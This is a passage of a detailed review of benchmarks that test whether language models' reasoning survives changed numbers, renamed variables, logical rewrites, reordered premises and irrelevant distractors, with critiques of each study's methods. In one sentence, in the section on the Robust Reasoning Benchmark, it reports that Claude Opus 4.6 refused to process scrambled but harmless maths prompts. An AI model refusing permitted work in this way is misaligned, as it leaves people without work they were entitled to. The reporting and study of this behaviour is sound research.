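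In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues made 100 templates of this kind from GSM8K problems, with number ranges close to the originals. Automated checks confirmed that none of the original values remained in the template, that those values satisfied the conditions, and that they led to the original answer. People then read ten random versions of each problem. The researchers filled each template 50 times, which gave them 50 parallel versions of a 100-question test, or 5,000 questions. After running all the models, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

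The models' scores on these parallel tests centred close to their scores on the original problems when only the names changed. Changing the numbers lowered the scores and spread them out more, and changing both names and numbers had a larger effect. The authors found it concerning that scores varied at all when only the names changed. They suggested that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

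That conclusion depends heavily on the changed numbers, which don't give an equivalent problem because the answer changes too. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found a statistically significant drop in only 8 of the 20 models it retested, and also found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the old ones.

New numbers can even change the method needed to solve a problem. In one GSM-Symbolic problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = 31 dollars, but an 8-minute call never reaches the second rate and needs only one multiplication. Restricting the range of call lengths can exclude such cases, but only if someone notices them.

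More recent models show the same contrast, though less strongly. Xu and colleagues made templates from 248 problems and filled each one five times. They report that new names alone didn't necessarily lower scores. On the English problems, new numbers lowered GPT-4.1's score from 96.4% to 81.5%, but GPT-5's only from 96.8% to 92.8% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 98.0% to 94.4%. All the models ran with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so these results probably understate the newer models' abilities.

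GPT-4.1's 15-point drop is surprising because the older GPT-4o lost almost nothing on GSM-Symbolic, and both benchmarks use templates based on grade-school problems. The choice of numbers, or some other detail of the templates, must make a large difference.

The numbers are harder to keep comparable in more difficult mathematics. Hong, Wu and colleagues introduced RV-Bench in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*. Each of its 230 questions has a small program that picks random values, calculates the answer and writes out the question. Half of the questions come from MATH and half from LeetCode, a programming practice site whose exercises the researchers rewrote as mathematics problems. Each program produced five versions of its question.

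In one MATH question, a right triangle has legs of 10 and 24, so its hypotenuse is 26 and the answer is 5/13. With random legs of 16 and 10, the reasoning is the same, but the hypotenuse is $\sqrt{356}$, which is no longer a whole number, and the answer is 0.85 after rounding. The researchers say they controlled the difficulty by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors.

| Model | Original MATH problems | New values | All five versions correct |
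|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 92.5% | 85.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.7% | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 57.4% |

(These are models from 2024 and early 2025.)

The errors behind these drops were concentrated in a few questions, which suggests something other than a general weakness with unfamiliar values. DeepSeek-R1 solved all 115 original MATH problems and got 43 of the 575 new versions wrong. At least 28 of those errors came from seven questions, on each of which it solved at most one new version. It may have memorised the answers to those seven originals. But o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also had seven such questions each. If the questions were the same for all four models, it is more likely that the new versions were much harder or that their answer programs had mistakes.

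### Renaming variables in competition mathematics

Hao and colleagues built PutnamGAP from 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam, a notoriously difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They made four renamed versions of each problem, using different kinds of variable name:

- A helpful description, such as "populationDensity".
- Unrelated words, such as "walnutVioletTerrace".
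- A misleading mathematical term, such as "primeFieldOrder" for an ordinary real number.
- Random characters, such as "xcQ7h2ZfRw9v".

The model o3 proposed the new names. A program rejected any that already appeared in the problem, and constants such as π kept their usual symbols. Because the renaming was one-to-one, no one had to judge whether the mathematics had stayed the same.

A fifth version changed the problem's parameters, and often its setting, while keeping the overall plan of the solution. This version needed much more checking. All five runs of o3 had to approve each new problem, twice in a row, and 64 of the 1,051 candidates needed repairs first. A manual check of 10% of the accepted problems found no substantive errors. But the five judges were all the same model, so they could easily have missed the same errors.

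The table gives four models' original scores and the change in percentage points for each version.

| Version | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 51.5% | 78.4% | 60.1% | 26.5% |
| Helpful names | +1.3 | −3.1 | −1.1 | −3.5 |
| Unrelated words | −3.8 | −4.1 | −3.4 | −4.3 |
| Misleading terms | −2.0 | −5.6 | −4.2 | −4.8 |
| Random characters | −4.7 | −5.4 | −4.8 | −5.1 |
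| Changed parameters | −12.9 | −14.9 | −14.6 | −12.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, o3's score drops by 4.7 points under renaming and 12.9 points under changed parameters. The 4.7-point drop is for renaming with random characters, the worst of the four kinds of renaming, and o3's average drop across all four was 2.3 points. Across the 18 models, helpful names lowered scores by 0.8 points on average, and each of the other kinds lowered them by about 3.

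Much of the 12.9 points may be due to the altered problems being harder. Another model, which was not shown any test results, compared each altered problem with its source and rated 487 of them harder and only 27 easier. Over the full set, the 18 models lost an average of 10 points, about 35% of their correct answers. On the 537 problems rated equally difficult, they lost 3.4 points, or 16%, which is still more than they lost from any kind of renaming on the same problems.

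As with paraphrase, overall accuracy changed only slightly, but results on many individual problems changed. Across all the models, about a third of the problems solved in the original form were answered incorrectly in a given renamed version. The main experiment ran each prompt only once, so some of these changes, perhaps most, could be ordinary variation between runs.

Renaming the variables is also not a strong test of memorisation, because the rest of a Putnam problem stays word for word the same and a model that has seen the problem could still recognise it. If the models had depended on the exact text, helpful names should have hurt them nearly as much as random characters did.

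A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, doesn't look more robust. On a sample of 100 problems, it lost 3.5 points with helpful names, 11.8 with random characters and 23.7 with changed parameters. Each comparison had fewer than 90 usable pairs, so these figures are rough.

### Renaming every term at once

In a planning problem, the model gets a list of allowed actions, a starting state and a goal, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 such problems, then replaced the name of every action, property and object with a random string. Conventional planning programs ignore what the names mean, so the change makes no difference to them. It mattered a great deal to earlier language models and much less to the latest one tested:

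| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought for the renamed problems, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens (pieces of words). Running out of tokens may therefore explain some of its 14 lost problems.

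Replacing names with random strings doesn't always hide where a problem comes from. In its chain of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight types of problem from their structure alone, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Recognising them could have helped it, but it lost only seven problems in total on the four types it never recognised, and a net seven on the four it did.

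*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found something similar with QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons at length, and a well-known puzzle about stacking blocks. When random strings replaced the names of the actions, the model recognised the puzzle and translated the strings back, using about 2,000 tokens. With other replacement names, it used 15,000 to 20,000 tokens and gave no sign of recognising the puzzle. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the names, so a test with only one set of names could have produced almost any result in that range. The model did worst when the names suggested a different but coherent subject, such as gardening or a court case, or pairs of opposite actions, such as "open" and "close".

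The evidence on random strings is mixed. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models had to apply the rules of a game over several moves. Random strings hurt performance the least of any replacement, unrelated dictionary words hurt it the most, and placeholders like "term1" and "term2" fell in between. In PutnamGAP, random characters hurt performance slightly more than misleading terms on average, possibly because a model writing a long proof has to copy a string like "xcQ7h2ZfRw9v" repeatedly without a mistake.

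Results for deduction are also unsettled. Zhou and colleagues report that models are particularly sensitive to changes in symbols, but a pilot in *INDUCTION* (2026) found no clear effect. The pilot asked models for a logical formula that fits a set of small examples, and replaced symbols such as P and Q with "Foo" and "Bar". GPT-5.2's correct answers rose from 20 to 22 out of 30, and Gemini 3's fell from 12 to 10.

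On easier planning problems, even misleading names may no longer affect some models' performance. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of problems from PlanBench, an older benchmark. Two of the sets use disguised or deceptive names. The model solved about 97% of the problems overall, with almost the same success rate on each set. However, PlanBench is public, and its block-stacking problems use at most five blocks, while those of Corrêa and colleagues use up to 477.

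## Rewriting by rules of logic and reordering premises

Paraphrasing relies on someone's judgment that two sentences mean the same thing, whereas the laws of logic guarantee that certain formulas are equivalent. A tester can translate a problem into formulas, replace one with an equivalent formula, and translate the result back into English. The guarantee doesn't cover the two translations, which cause many of the problems in published tests. In the two largest recent studies, models changed their answers on about 21% to 38% of such variants, but it's unclear how many of these changes were failures of logic.

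### From English to formulas and back

Most of these tests use first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for individuals, their properties and relations, and words like "every" and "not". The symbol $\forall x$ means "for every x", $\to$ means "if … then", $\neg$ means "not", $\land$ means "and", and $\lor$ means "or". For problem (B), let $G(x)$ mean "x is a guide at the museum", $S(x)$ mean "x speaks Greek", and $i$ stand for Ivo. The premises are then $\forall x\,(G(x) \to S(x))$ and $\neg S(i)$, and the statement in question is $G(i)$.

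| Rewrite | Formula | English |
|---|---|---|
| None (source) | $\forall x\,(G(x) \to S(x))$ | Every guide at the museum speaks Greek. |
| Contraposition | $\forall x\,(\neg S(x) \to \neg G(x))$ | Anyone who does not speak Greek is not a guide at the museum. |
| Material implication | $\forall x\,(\neg G(x) \lor S(x))$ | Everyone either is not a guide at the museum or speaks Greek. |
| Double negation | $\forall x\,(G(x) \to \neg\neg S(x))$ | If someone is a guide at the museum, it is not the case that they do not speak Greek. |
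| De Morgan's law | $\forall x\,\neg(G(x) \land \neg S(x))$ | Nobody is both a guide at the museum and a person who does not speak Greek. |
| Premise reordering | $\neg S(i),\ \forall x\,(G(x) \to S(x))$ | Ivo does not speak Greek. Every guide at the museum speaks Greek. |

The question is still whether Ivo is a guide at the museum, and the label is still False, because every version of the rule excludes only guides who don't speak Greek.

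Not every law fits every problem, since contraposition needs an "if … then" and De Morgan's laws need an "and" or an "or". *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) matches rewrites to types of question and makes four for each source problem. Some of its problems are traps. For example, if every dog is a mammal and this animal is a mammal, it is not necessarily a dog, and the answer is still no when the rule becomes "if something is not a mammal, then it is not a dog".

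The same rewrite can make one problem easier and another harder. Contraposition saves the solver a step in (B), but it makes this problem harder: "Ana is a guide at the museum. Does Ana speak Greek?" The source rule gives the answer directly. With the contraposed rule, the solver has to suppose that Ana doesn't speak Greek and derive a contradiction.

Translating the logic back into English can also introduce errors. Many people read "either … or" as "one or the other but not both", which makes the material-implication version of (B) also exclude Greek speakers who aren't guides. The label doesn't change here, because Ivo is still not a guide. But if the second premise were "Ivo speaks Greek", the label would change from Unknown to True.

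### Twenty relations and six models

The broadest test of this kind is LGMT, by Zhou and colleagues. They started from three deduction benchmarks, including FOLIO, whose problems come in both English and formulas. A program changed the formulas, and a language model translated the results into English, with instructions not to reason or simplify. Without such instructions, a translator might well remove a double negation. They defined 20 metamorphic relations, which yielded 76,298 candidate pairs of source and variant, and tested 3,091 of these pairs, with at most 200 per relation.

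| Level of the change | Relations | Example with problem (B) | Average flip rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 10 | Everyone either is not a guide at the museum or speaks Greek. | 24.81% | 21.36% to 27.86% |
| Symbol | 2 | Every P is a Q. c is not a Q. Is c a P? | 33.06% | 27.75% to 36.50% |
| Premise | 5 | Ivo does not speak Greek. Every guide at the museum speaks Greek. | 16.33% | 10.60% to 21.90% |
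| Conclusion | 3 | Is it true that Ivo is a guide at the museum or five times five equals one? | 33.78% | 26.33% to 40.17% |

Across all the relations, Claude 4.5 Sonnet flipped least often (20.84% of pairs) and DeepSeek Reasoner most often (29.44%). GPT-5.2 (26.76%), Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek Chat and o4-mini fell in between. All six models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

Zhou and colleagues also report a "hidden defect rate", the share of pairs in which the model answered the source correctly and then gave a different answer to the variant. It ranged from 12.56% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 16.50% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 answered 73.34% of the sources correctly but got both versions right in only 56.84% of pairs, so it got the variant wrong for more than a fifth of the sources it had answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmarks overestimate how reliably models reason.

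But the study reports no repeat runs of the same prompt, so some of these flips may be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers set the models to always choose the most probable next token, which reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. This setting wasn't available for the two reasoning models. The premise-level results suggest that the variation could be large. Reordering the premises, repeating one, adding an irrelevant one and splitting one in two are quite different changes, yet each produced flips in 14% to 16% of pairs. We would expect such similar rates if most of those flips had little to do with the change itself.

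The highest rate at the formula level, 35.61%, is for renaming a variable, for example from $x$ to $y$. Ordinary English has no $x$ or $y$, so renaming should not change the prompt. The percentages imply that the test included only 22 pairs, but the result still suggests that the translator's wording caused some of the flips.

The conclusion-level changes are not quite equivalent in English. Adding "or something false" to a statement makes no difference in logic, but "five times five equals one" is false because of arithmetic, which the premises don't contain. Unknown is therefore a defensible answer to the example in the table if a model uses only the premises of (B). This kind of addition caused the most flips of any relation, 37.50% on average and 53% for DeepSeek Reasoner.

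The symbol-level rate doesn't measure the effect of renaming alone either. In the paper's detailed example, the variant changes the names and also replaces the source's ordinary English with stiff sentences such as "for all x, if x has property Pre1".

That example is also wrong. Its source is about a text-summarization model trained with machine learning algorithms, and the conclusion that supervised learning is used to train it is True. In the variant, "bears relation Pre5 to" replaces "is trained with". All five premises are about what holds *if* the model bears that relation to something, or if something has a certain property. None states that the model does bear the relation to anything. The conclusion is that it bears the relation to at least one thing, so the correct label is Unknown.

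The tested model answered Unknown and gave this very reason, and the paper presents the answer as a typical failure. The fault lies in the formulas, which left out something that the English had taken for granted. (The authors' audit put false reports at 1.38%, but it compared variants with their formulas, not formulas with the source English.)

### Rewriting every rule in a chain

Liu and colleagues generated their own problems, so each one had a formula from the start. Every problem has some facts and a chain of rules, and each rule yields a new fact that the next one uses. In one example, Aurora studies cinema, people who study cinema appreciate film history, and if Aurora appreciates film history, she contributes to film preservation. They left the facts and the question unchanged and rewrote the rules by material implication, double negation or De Morgan's laws. In a mixed version, they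 chose a rewrite at random for each step.

The three models they tested lost up to 20 percentage points on the mixed version. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite fell to 67.7% and Qwen3-Next-80B to 66.9%. The flip rates of 21.1% to 37.5% mentioned earlier come from the same comparison. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they also measured how often each model gave conflicting answers to the source wording, and the rewrites caused about 20 percentage points more disagreement.

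Perhaps the rewritten rules are just harder to read, since rewriting can make them ambiguous. The paper's sample rewrites by material implication have the form "It is not the case that Ivo is a guide, or he speaks Greek", which could mean $\neg G(i) \lor S(i)$ or $\neg(G(i) \lor S(i))$. Only the comma indicates that the first reading is intended.

The Aurora example has another flaw. In the source, people who study cinema "can appreciate" film history, but the next rule applies only to someone who "appreciates" it. The material-implication version drops the "can". A very literal reader would therefore judge the claim that Aurora contributes to film preservation to be unknown in the source but true in the variant.

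Liu and colleagues respond in two ways to the objection that difficulty causes the flips. First, they compared the mixed version with versions that are about as complicated. Qwen3-Next-80B still flipped on 19.2% of problems between the mixed and material-implication versions, and on 18.3% between the mixed and double-negation versions, compared with 2.6% between repeat runs. Second, the flips went both ways, whereas they argue that difficulty would mostly turn correct answers into incorrect ones. Between the mixed and material-implication versions, o3 went from correct to incorrect on 12.5% of problems and from incorrect to correct on 10.8%.

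The second reply fails because two equally hard versions would also produce symmetric flips. Suppose hard text makes a model err at random, so that it answers each version correctly with probability $p$. The chance that it gets only the first version right is $p(1-p)$, and the chance that it gets only the second right is the same. With $p = 0.865$, about 11.7% of problems would flip in each direction, which is very close to o3's results.

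Difficulty would show up in the comparison with the source problems, where the flips can't be symmetric because the share of problems going from correct to incorrect, minus the share going from incorrect to correct, always equals the loss in accuracy. If a model loses 20 points, then even at the highest flip rate of 37.5%, at most 8.75% of problems can have gone from incorrect to correct, compared with 28.75% from correct to incorrect.

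The first reply is stronger, but it depends on the 2.6% baseline, which comes from the easier source wording. An experiment that runs the same rewritten prompt twice is missing. If Qwen3-Next-80B's two answers differed on about 19% of the material-implication problems, uncertainty about hard text would explain its flips. If they differed on only 3%, the model must be treating the source and rewritten forms differently in a stable way, either because it fails to identify them as equivalent or because one of them is ambiguous.

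### Restating a relation in inverse form

A much simpler rewrite restates a relation from the other side, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". This isn't strictly a law of logic, because it depends on what "in front of" and "behind" mean, but both sentences are easy to read.

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) built a test from it. Each problem compares neighbours in a line of 4 to 1,024 people, with the comparisons in shuffled order, and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The table shows how two models did on 1,800 problems when the researchers changed one thing at a time. "Same" is the share of problems on which the model's answer matched its answer to the source prompt.

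| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1 correct | GPT-4.1 same | GPT-5 correct | GPT-5 same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sent again) | 93.4% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Premises reordered | 93.2% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| A quarter of premises restated | 92.6% | 91.3% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| Half restated | 90.3% | 89.9% | 84.8% | 85.5% |
| All restated | 84.1% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% |

Restating every premise with "behind" lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 9 points and GPT-5's by about 12. The question still used "in front of", so part of the drop may come from the mismatch between the question and the premises rather than from the word "behind".

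These problems need less reasoning than they seem to, because the person at the front appears in only one comparison and a solver can ignore the others. In the source version, a model could even rely on a crude cue and answer "yes" if Amy's name comes first in her sentence. Restating all the premises reverses that cue, so a model that relied on it would get every restated problem wrong. GPT-4.1 got 84% of them right, so it mostly used a better method.

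Accuracy depended on which premises were restated. An earlier version of the test restated only premises from the back of the line. Jiang and Zhai then used the same problems but spread the same number of restatements evenly along the line. This lowered accuracy in 43 of 50 combinations of model and vocabulary, by up to 7.7 points. A likely reason is that restating only premises from the back usually leaves the sentence about the front person unchanged, and that sentence is enough to answer the question.

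For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, this choice even determined whether inverse phrasing appeared to help or hurt. The model solved 77.1% of the source problems, 82.6% of those with the back of the line restated, and 74.9% of those with restatements spread along the line.

Accuracy also depends on the vocabulary. When the problems used "left of" and "right of" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1 did better on the restated problems (83.8%) than on the sources (70.9%). It answered "yes" to 78% of the source prompts, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. With invented words for directions, Qwen3.5-27B got only 54.6% of the restated problems right, even though the prompt gave the rule for inverting those words. It did far better with "more zorbic than" and "less zorbic than", probably because "more" and "less" already show which way the relation goes.

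The six models in the main experiment had reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, and had to answer with just "yes" or "no". With reasoning at its highest setting, GPT-5.4 solved 99.9% of the source problems and 99.4% of the restated ones. This is the best evidence that a recent model can handle the rewrite when it can work through the problem, although those restatements were the easier kind.

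In a separate test with 2,048 people, the same model at the same setting scored 94% on the source problems and 65% on the restated ones. Here the restatements fell at random along the line, so the drop could come from the length, the spread or both.

Jiang and Zhai's repeat runs also help interpret symmetric flips. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the source problems and 72.0% on the restated ones. It went from correct to incorrect on 278 problems and from incorrect to correct on 314, or 32.9% of the pairs in total. But it also changed its answer on 24.9% of problems when it got the identical prompt again, so random variation could account for about three quarters of these flips.

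Models were also less stable on problems that were hard for them. GPT-4.1 solved 93.1% of the source problems and gave inconsistent answers on 3.6% when rerun, whereas Qwen3.5-9B solved 55.6% and gave inconsistent answers on 35.2%. Qwen3-Next-80B's 2.6% baseline comes only from the original rules in Liu and colleagues' dataset, so it is probably too low for the rewritten rules if those were harder for the model. Jiang and Zhai make the same point about their own baseline, which also comes only from source prompts.

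They also found flips with a milder rewrite, which turned "If a and b, then c" into "c holds whenever a and b hold". For each of eight models, average accuracy differed by less than two points between the two wordings, but the model answered exactly one of the two versions correctly in 18.0% to 31.6% of pairs. This test had no repeat runs, so we can't tell how many of those flips the new wording caused.

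### Changing the order of the premises

Reordering premises doesn't change what they entail, so it is the simplest equivalence to guarantee. The tester only has to watch for words like "he" or "then" that refer back to an earlier sentence. But in a story problem like (A), the order can affect the meaning, as in the earlier example with the pencils and the brother.

The order of premises can still matter to a solver. If the premises are, in order, that Ana is a guide, that every guide speaks Greek, and that everyone who speaks Greek can read the inscription, the solver can use each one as soon as it appears. In the reverse order, the solver reads both rules before it has anyone to apply them to.

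In 2024, Xinyun Chen and colleagues tested the effect of premise order on deduction and school arithmetic. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), performance fell by over 30% when the premises were not in the order a proof uses them. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from two premises, one general ("birds fly") and one specific. On one type of inference, putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's.

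People are also sensitive to the order of premises. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites a 1997 experiment on this. It also found that reversing the premises made most of the models it tested less likely to commit certain fallacies. A solver affected by order may still be reasoning, since people who reason are affected too.

More recent results are mixed. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested models on several types of generated logic puzzle. Each puzzle was a long list of short clauses, presented either in the generator's order or in random order. The order had a statistically significant effect on every type. Shuffling helped on one type, possibly because it broke up runs of related clauses that had led the models to settle on a wrong structure early.

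In LGMT, reordering caused flips in 14.83% of pairs on average, ranging from 8.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 21% for DeepSeek Reasoner, but the test had no repeat runs for comparison. Jiang and Zhai compared reordering with sending the identical prompt again and found a small effect. Reordering lowered agreement by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.6 points for GPT-5.

Accuracy barely changed in that test, but this is little evidence about whether premise order matters, because the source premises were already in random order. Reshuffling them replaced one random order with another, so average accuracy should be the same apart from chance. To repeat the 2024 test on a current model, a researcher would have to compare premises in the order the proof uses them with shuffled premises.

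The order of the premises may also change a model's internal representations without changing its answer. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) studies this effect in models that solve reordered problems successfully.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 14 reversible changes to the text of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and told the model how to undo each one. Two of the changes resemble the rewrites above. One reverses the order of the sentences, and the other inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Most of the others scramble the text itself, for example by spelling every word backwards or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid.

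GPT-5.4 lost 7% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10%, while two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, lost 55% and 47%. The paper concludes that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting.

However, much of this gap probably comes from the difficulty of decoding the prompts. All the models coped fairly well with "not not" and similar substitutions, and the open models did worst when they had to reassemble words from single characters, which is hard for models that read text in larger chunks. They also had to decode and solve each problem within 32,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 41.7%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. According to the paper, its safety filters may have misclassified them as attempts to manipulate it.

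## Adding irrelevant facts

Adding a distractor leaves every sentence of the original problem in place, so only the new sentence could change the answer. In deduction problems, logic alone determines whether it does, but in story problems this also depends on how people read the sentence, which makes many published results hard to interpret. In two well-known tests from 2023 and 2024, one extra sentence often lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points or more. A 2026 re-test suggests that many such sentences give readers a fair reason to change the answer. After the testers removed those sentences, three models, one of them from 2024, showed no detectable drop in accuracy.

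### Which premises are safe to add

Suppose the premises $\Gamma$ entail $q$, and a tester adds a statement $d$. Every situation in which $\Gamma$ and $d$ are all true is also a situation in which $\Gamma$ is true, so $q$ must be true there as well:

$$\Gamma \models q \;\Rightarrow\; \Gamma \cup \{d\} \models q.$$

Deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that if a set of premises entails $q$, it still entails $q$ after more premises are added. The same is true of not-$q$, so an answer of True or False stays correct after any addition that is consistent with the premises. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) rely on this property in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* when they add unrelated sentences to deduction problems and keep the original answers.

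The label Unknown is less secure because it means that the premises allow one situation in which $q$ is true and another in which it is false, and a new premise can rule out one of them. In the reversed version of (B), everyone who speaks Greek is a guide and Ivo doesn't speak Greek. The label is Unknown, but adding "Every guide at the museum speaks Greek" changes it to False. "Ivo leads tours at the museum" would also be a poor distractor, because a reader could easily take it to mean that he is a guide, even though it doesn't strictly entail that.

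Some additions are safe whatever the label. A statement that the premises already entail rules out nothing, and neither does one that is true in every situation, such as "True is not false", which Hoppe and colleagues used as one type of noise. A statement whose names and predicates are all new to the problem, such as "Lena owns a bicycle", is normally safe too. Both of the situations behind an Unknown label can include Lena and her bicycle without any change to Ivo. Often only the predicate needs to be new. Adding "Ivo speaks Italian" doesn't affect the label, because Ivo could speak Italian whether or not he is a guide.

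Facts that each leave the label unchanged may change it when added together. On its own, "Everyone who speaks Italian is a guide at the museum" leaves the reversed problem Unknown, since Ivo may not speak Italian. If the tester also adds "Ivo speaks Italian", the label becomes True. A tester who adds several facts therefore has to check the whole set, preferably with a theorem prover, a program that works out what a set of formulas entails.

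Distractors that apply existing predicates to a new name need some care because they can change the answers to some questions. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) describes distractors that match the problem's topic but are about someone else. For (B), one could be "Lena is a guide at the museum". This doesn't affect the question about Ivo, but it would change the label of "Does anyone speak Greek?" from Unknown to True.

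*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a distractor as a rule that shares some predicates with the premises, is not itself a premise, and leaves the label of every conclusion unchanged. Read literally, this definition is too strict. The added rule is itself a possible conclusion, and adding it makes it True. Since its label can't change, it must have been True already, so only rules that the premises already entail would qualify.

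A more useful method in their generator copies a rule and replaces one term with a new predicate, which could turn "every guide speaks Greek" into "every guide wears a badge". The premises of (B) don't entail the new rule, but adding it can't change the label of any conclusion that doesn't mention badges. Because each new predicate occurs in only one added rule, adding several such rules together also can't change the label of any conclusion that doesn't mention the new predicates.

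### Why story problems are different

Monotonicity doesn't guarantee that the answer to (A) stays the same when facts are added, because the text doesn't strictly entail 29. The reader gets 29 by assuming that the story mentions everything that matters.

Readers also assume the converse, that whatever the story mentions matters. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims, including the maxim of relation, which *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) gives as "Be relevant". Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber developed relevance theory from this idea, and it explains the expectation in terms of effort. As *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) summarises it, listeners expect a sentence that takes effort to interpret to be worth that effort.

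A reader who sees "5 of the pencils are broken" looks for a reason the sentence is there, and the obvious one is that broken pencils don't count. School exercises strengthen this habit because they usually contain only the numbers needed to solve them. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and even some adults solve fewer problems, so a model that makes this kind of mistake isn't necessarily reasoning differently from people.

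A tester needs to check that an added fact leaves the literal answer unchanged and that it gives a sensible reader no good reason to think the answer has changed. Many clauses meet only the first condition.

### Designing a distractor

Here are three sentences that a tester could insert just before the question in (A):

| Kind | Added sentence | Number of pencils Mara keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The shop also sells 5 kinds of eraser. | 29 |
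| Tempting | 5 of the pencils are slightly shorter than the rest. | 29 |
| Ambiguous | 5 of the pencils are broken. | 29, or as few as 24 if she throws the broken ones away |

The clean sentence contains a number but is unrelated to the pencil count. The tempting one is about the pencils being counted, and a careless solver might subtract 5, but short pencils still count. With the ambiguous one, no single answer is clearly right. Even if Mara throws the broken pencils away, some of them may be among the 7 she gave to her brother. The tester could fix the problem by asking "How many of these pencils, broken or not, does she keep?"

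All three sentences use the number 5, so a model that subtracts it gets 24 and one that adds it gets 34. Neither answer is likely to come from another mistake. If the added number were 7, a model that subtracted it in place of the brother's 7 would still get 29, and the tester wouldn't notice the error.

*DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) sorts distractors by what makes them irrelevant. The first kind gives a quantity that belongs to someone or something else ("Her cousin has 5 pencils"). Another gives a different property of the same objects ("Each pencil is 18 centimetres long"). The last describes an event with no effect ("Mara thinks about giving 5 more pencils to a friend but decides against it"). A solver has to read this last kind correctly to see that the event has no effect.

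The position of the irrelevant sentence matters too. Shi and colleagues put it immediately before the question, whereas Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, shuffled theirs in among the relevant sentences. Hoppe and colleagues put theirs before the first premise to avoid separating a word like "he" from the name it refers to. The tempting sentence above couldn't go there, because there are no pencils yet at the start of (A).

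Putting a distractor just before the question can change the question's meaning. In "Her cousin has 5 pencils. How many of these pencils does she keep?", the question seems to be about the cousin instead of Mara. The tester would have to move the distractor or replace "she" with "Mara".

The tester also chooses how many distractors to add and how long they are. Every added fact makes the prompt longer, so if accuracy falls as the number of distractors rises, the cause could be their content or just the amount of text.

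### GSM-IC

Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences to 100 GSM8K problems. They filled in templates such as "The shoe size of [someone] is [a number]" to get 58,052 variants, and checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and didn't affect the answers. They then tested models on a sample of 4,000 variants.

Their main model was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. Writing out a chain of thought, it solved 95.0% of the source problems and 72.4% of the variants. It solved only 6 of the 100 problems under every distractor in the sample, although this is a harsh measure, because each problem had about 40 variants and one slip was enough to fail. The type of sentence made a clear difference:

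| Property of the added sentence | Accuracy if yes | Accuracy if no |
|---|---|---|
| On the same topic as the problem | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Mentions a person from the problem ("Jeanne's sister") | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Its number is similar in size to the problem's numbers | 70.2% | 74.6% |

A number counted as similar if it was within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution.

The model sometimes failed without using the irrelevant number. In one problem, Maria's 8-dollar bar of soap lasts two months, so she needs six bars a year, for 48 dollars. The added sentence was about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. The model ignored the two months, multiplied 8 by 12 and answered 96. With another style of prompt, it used the neighbour's 10 months in the calculation and got 960.

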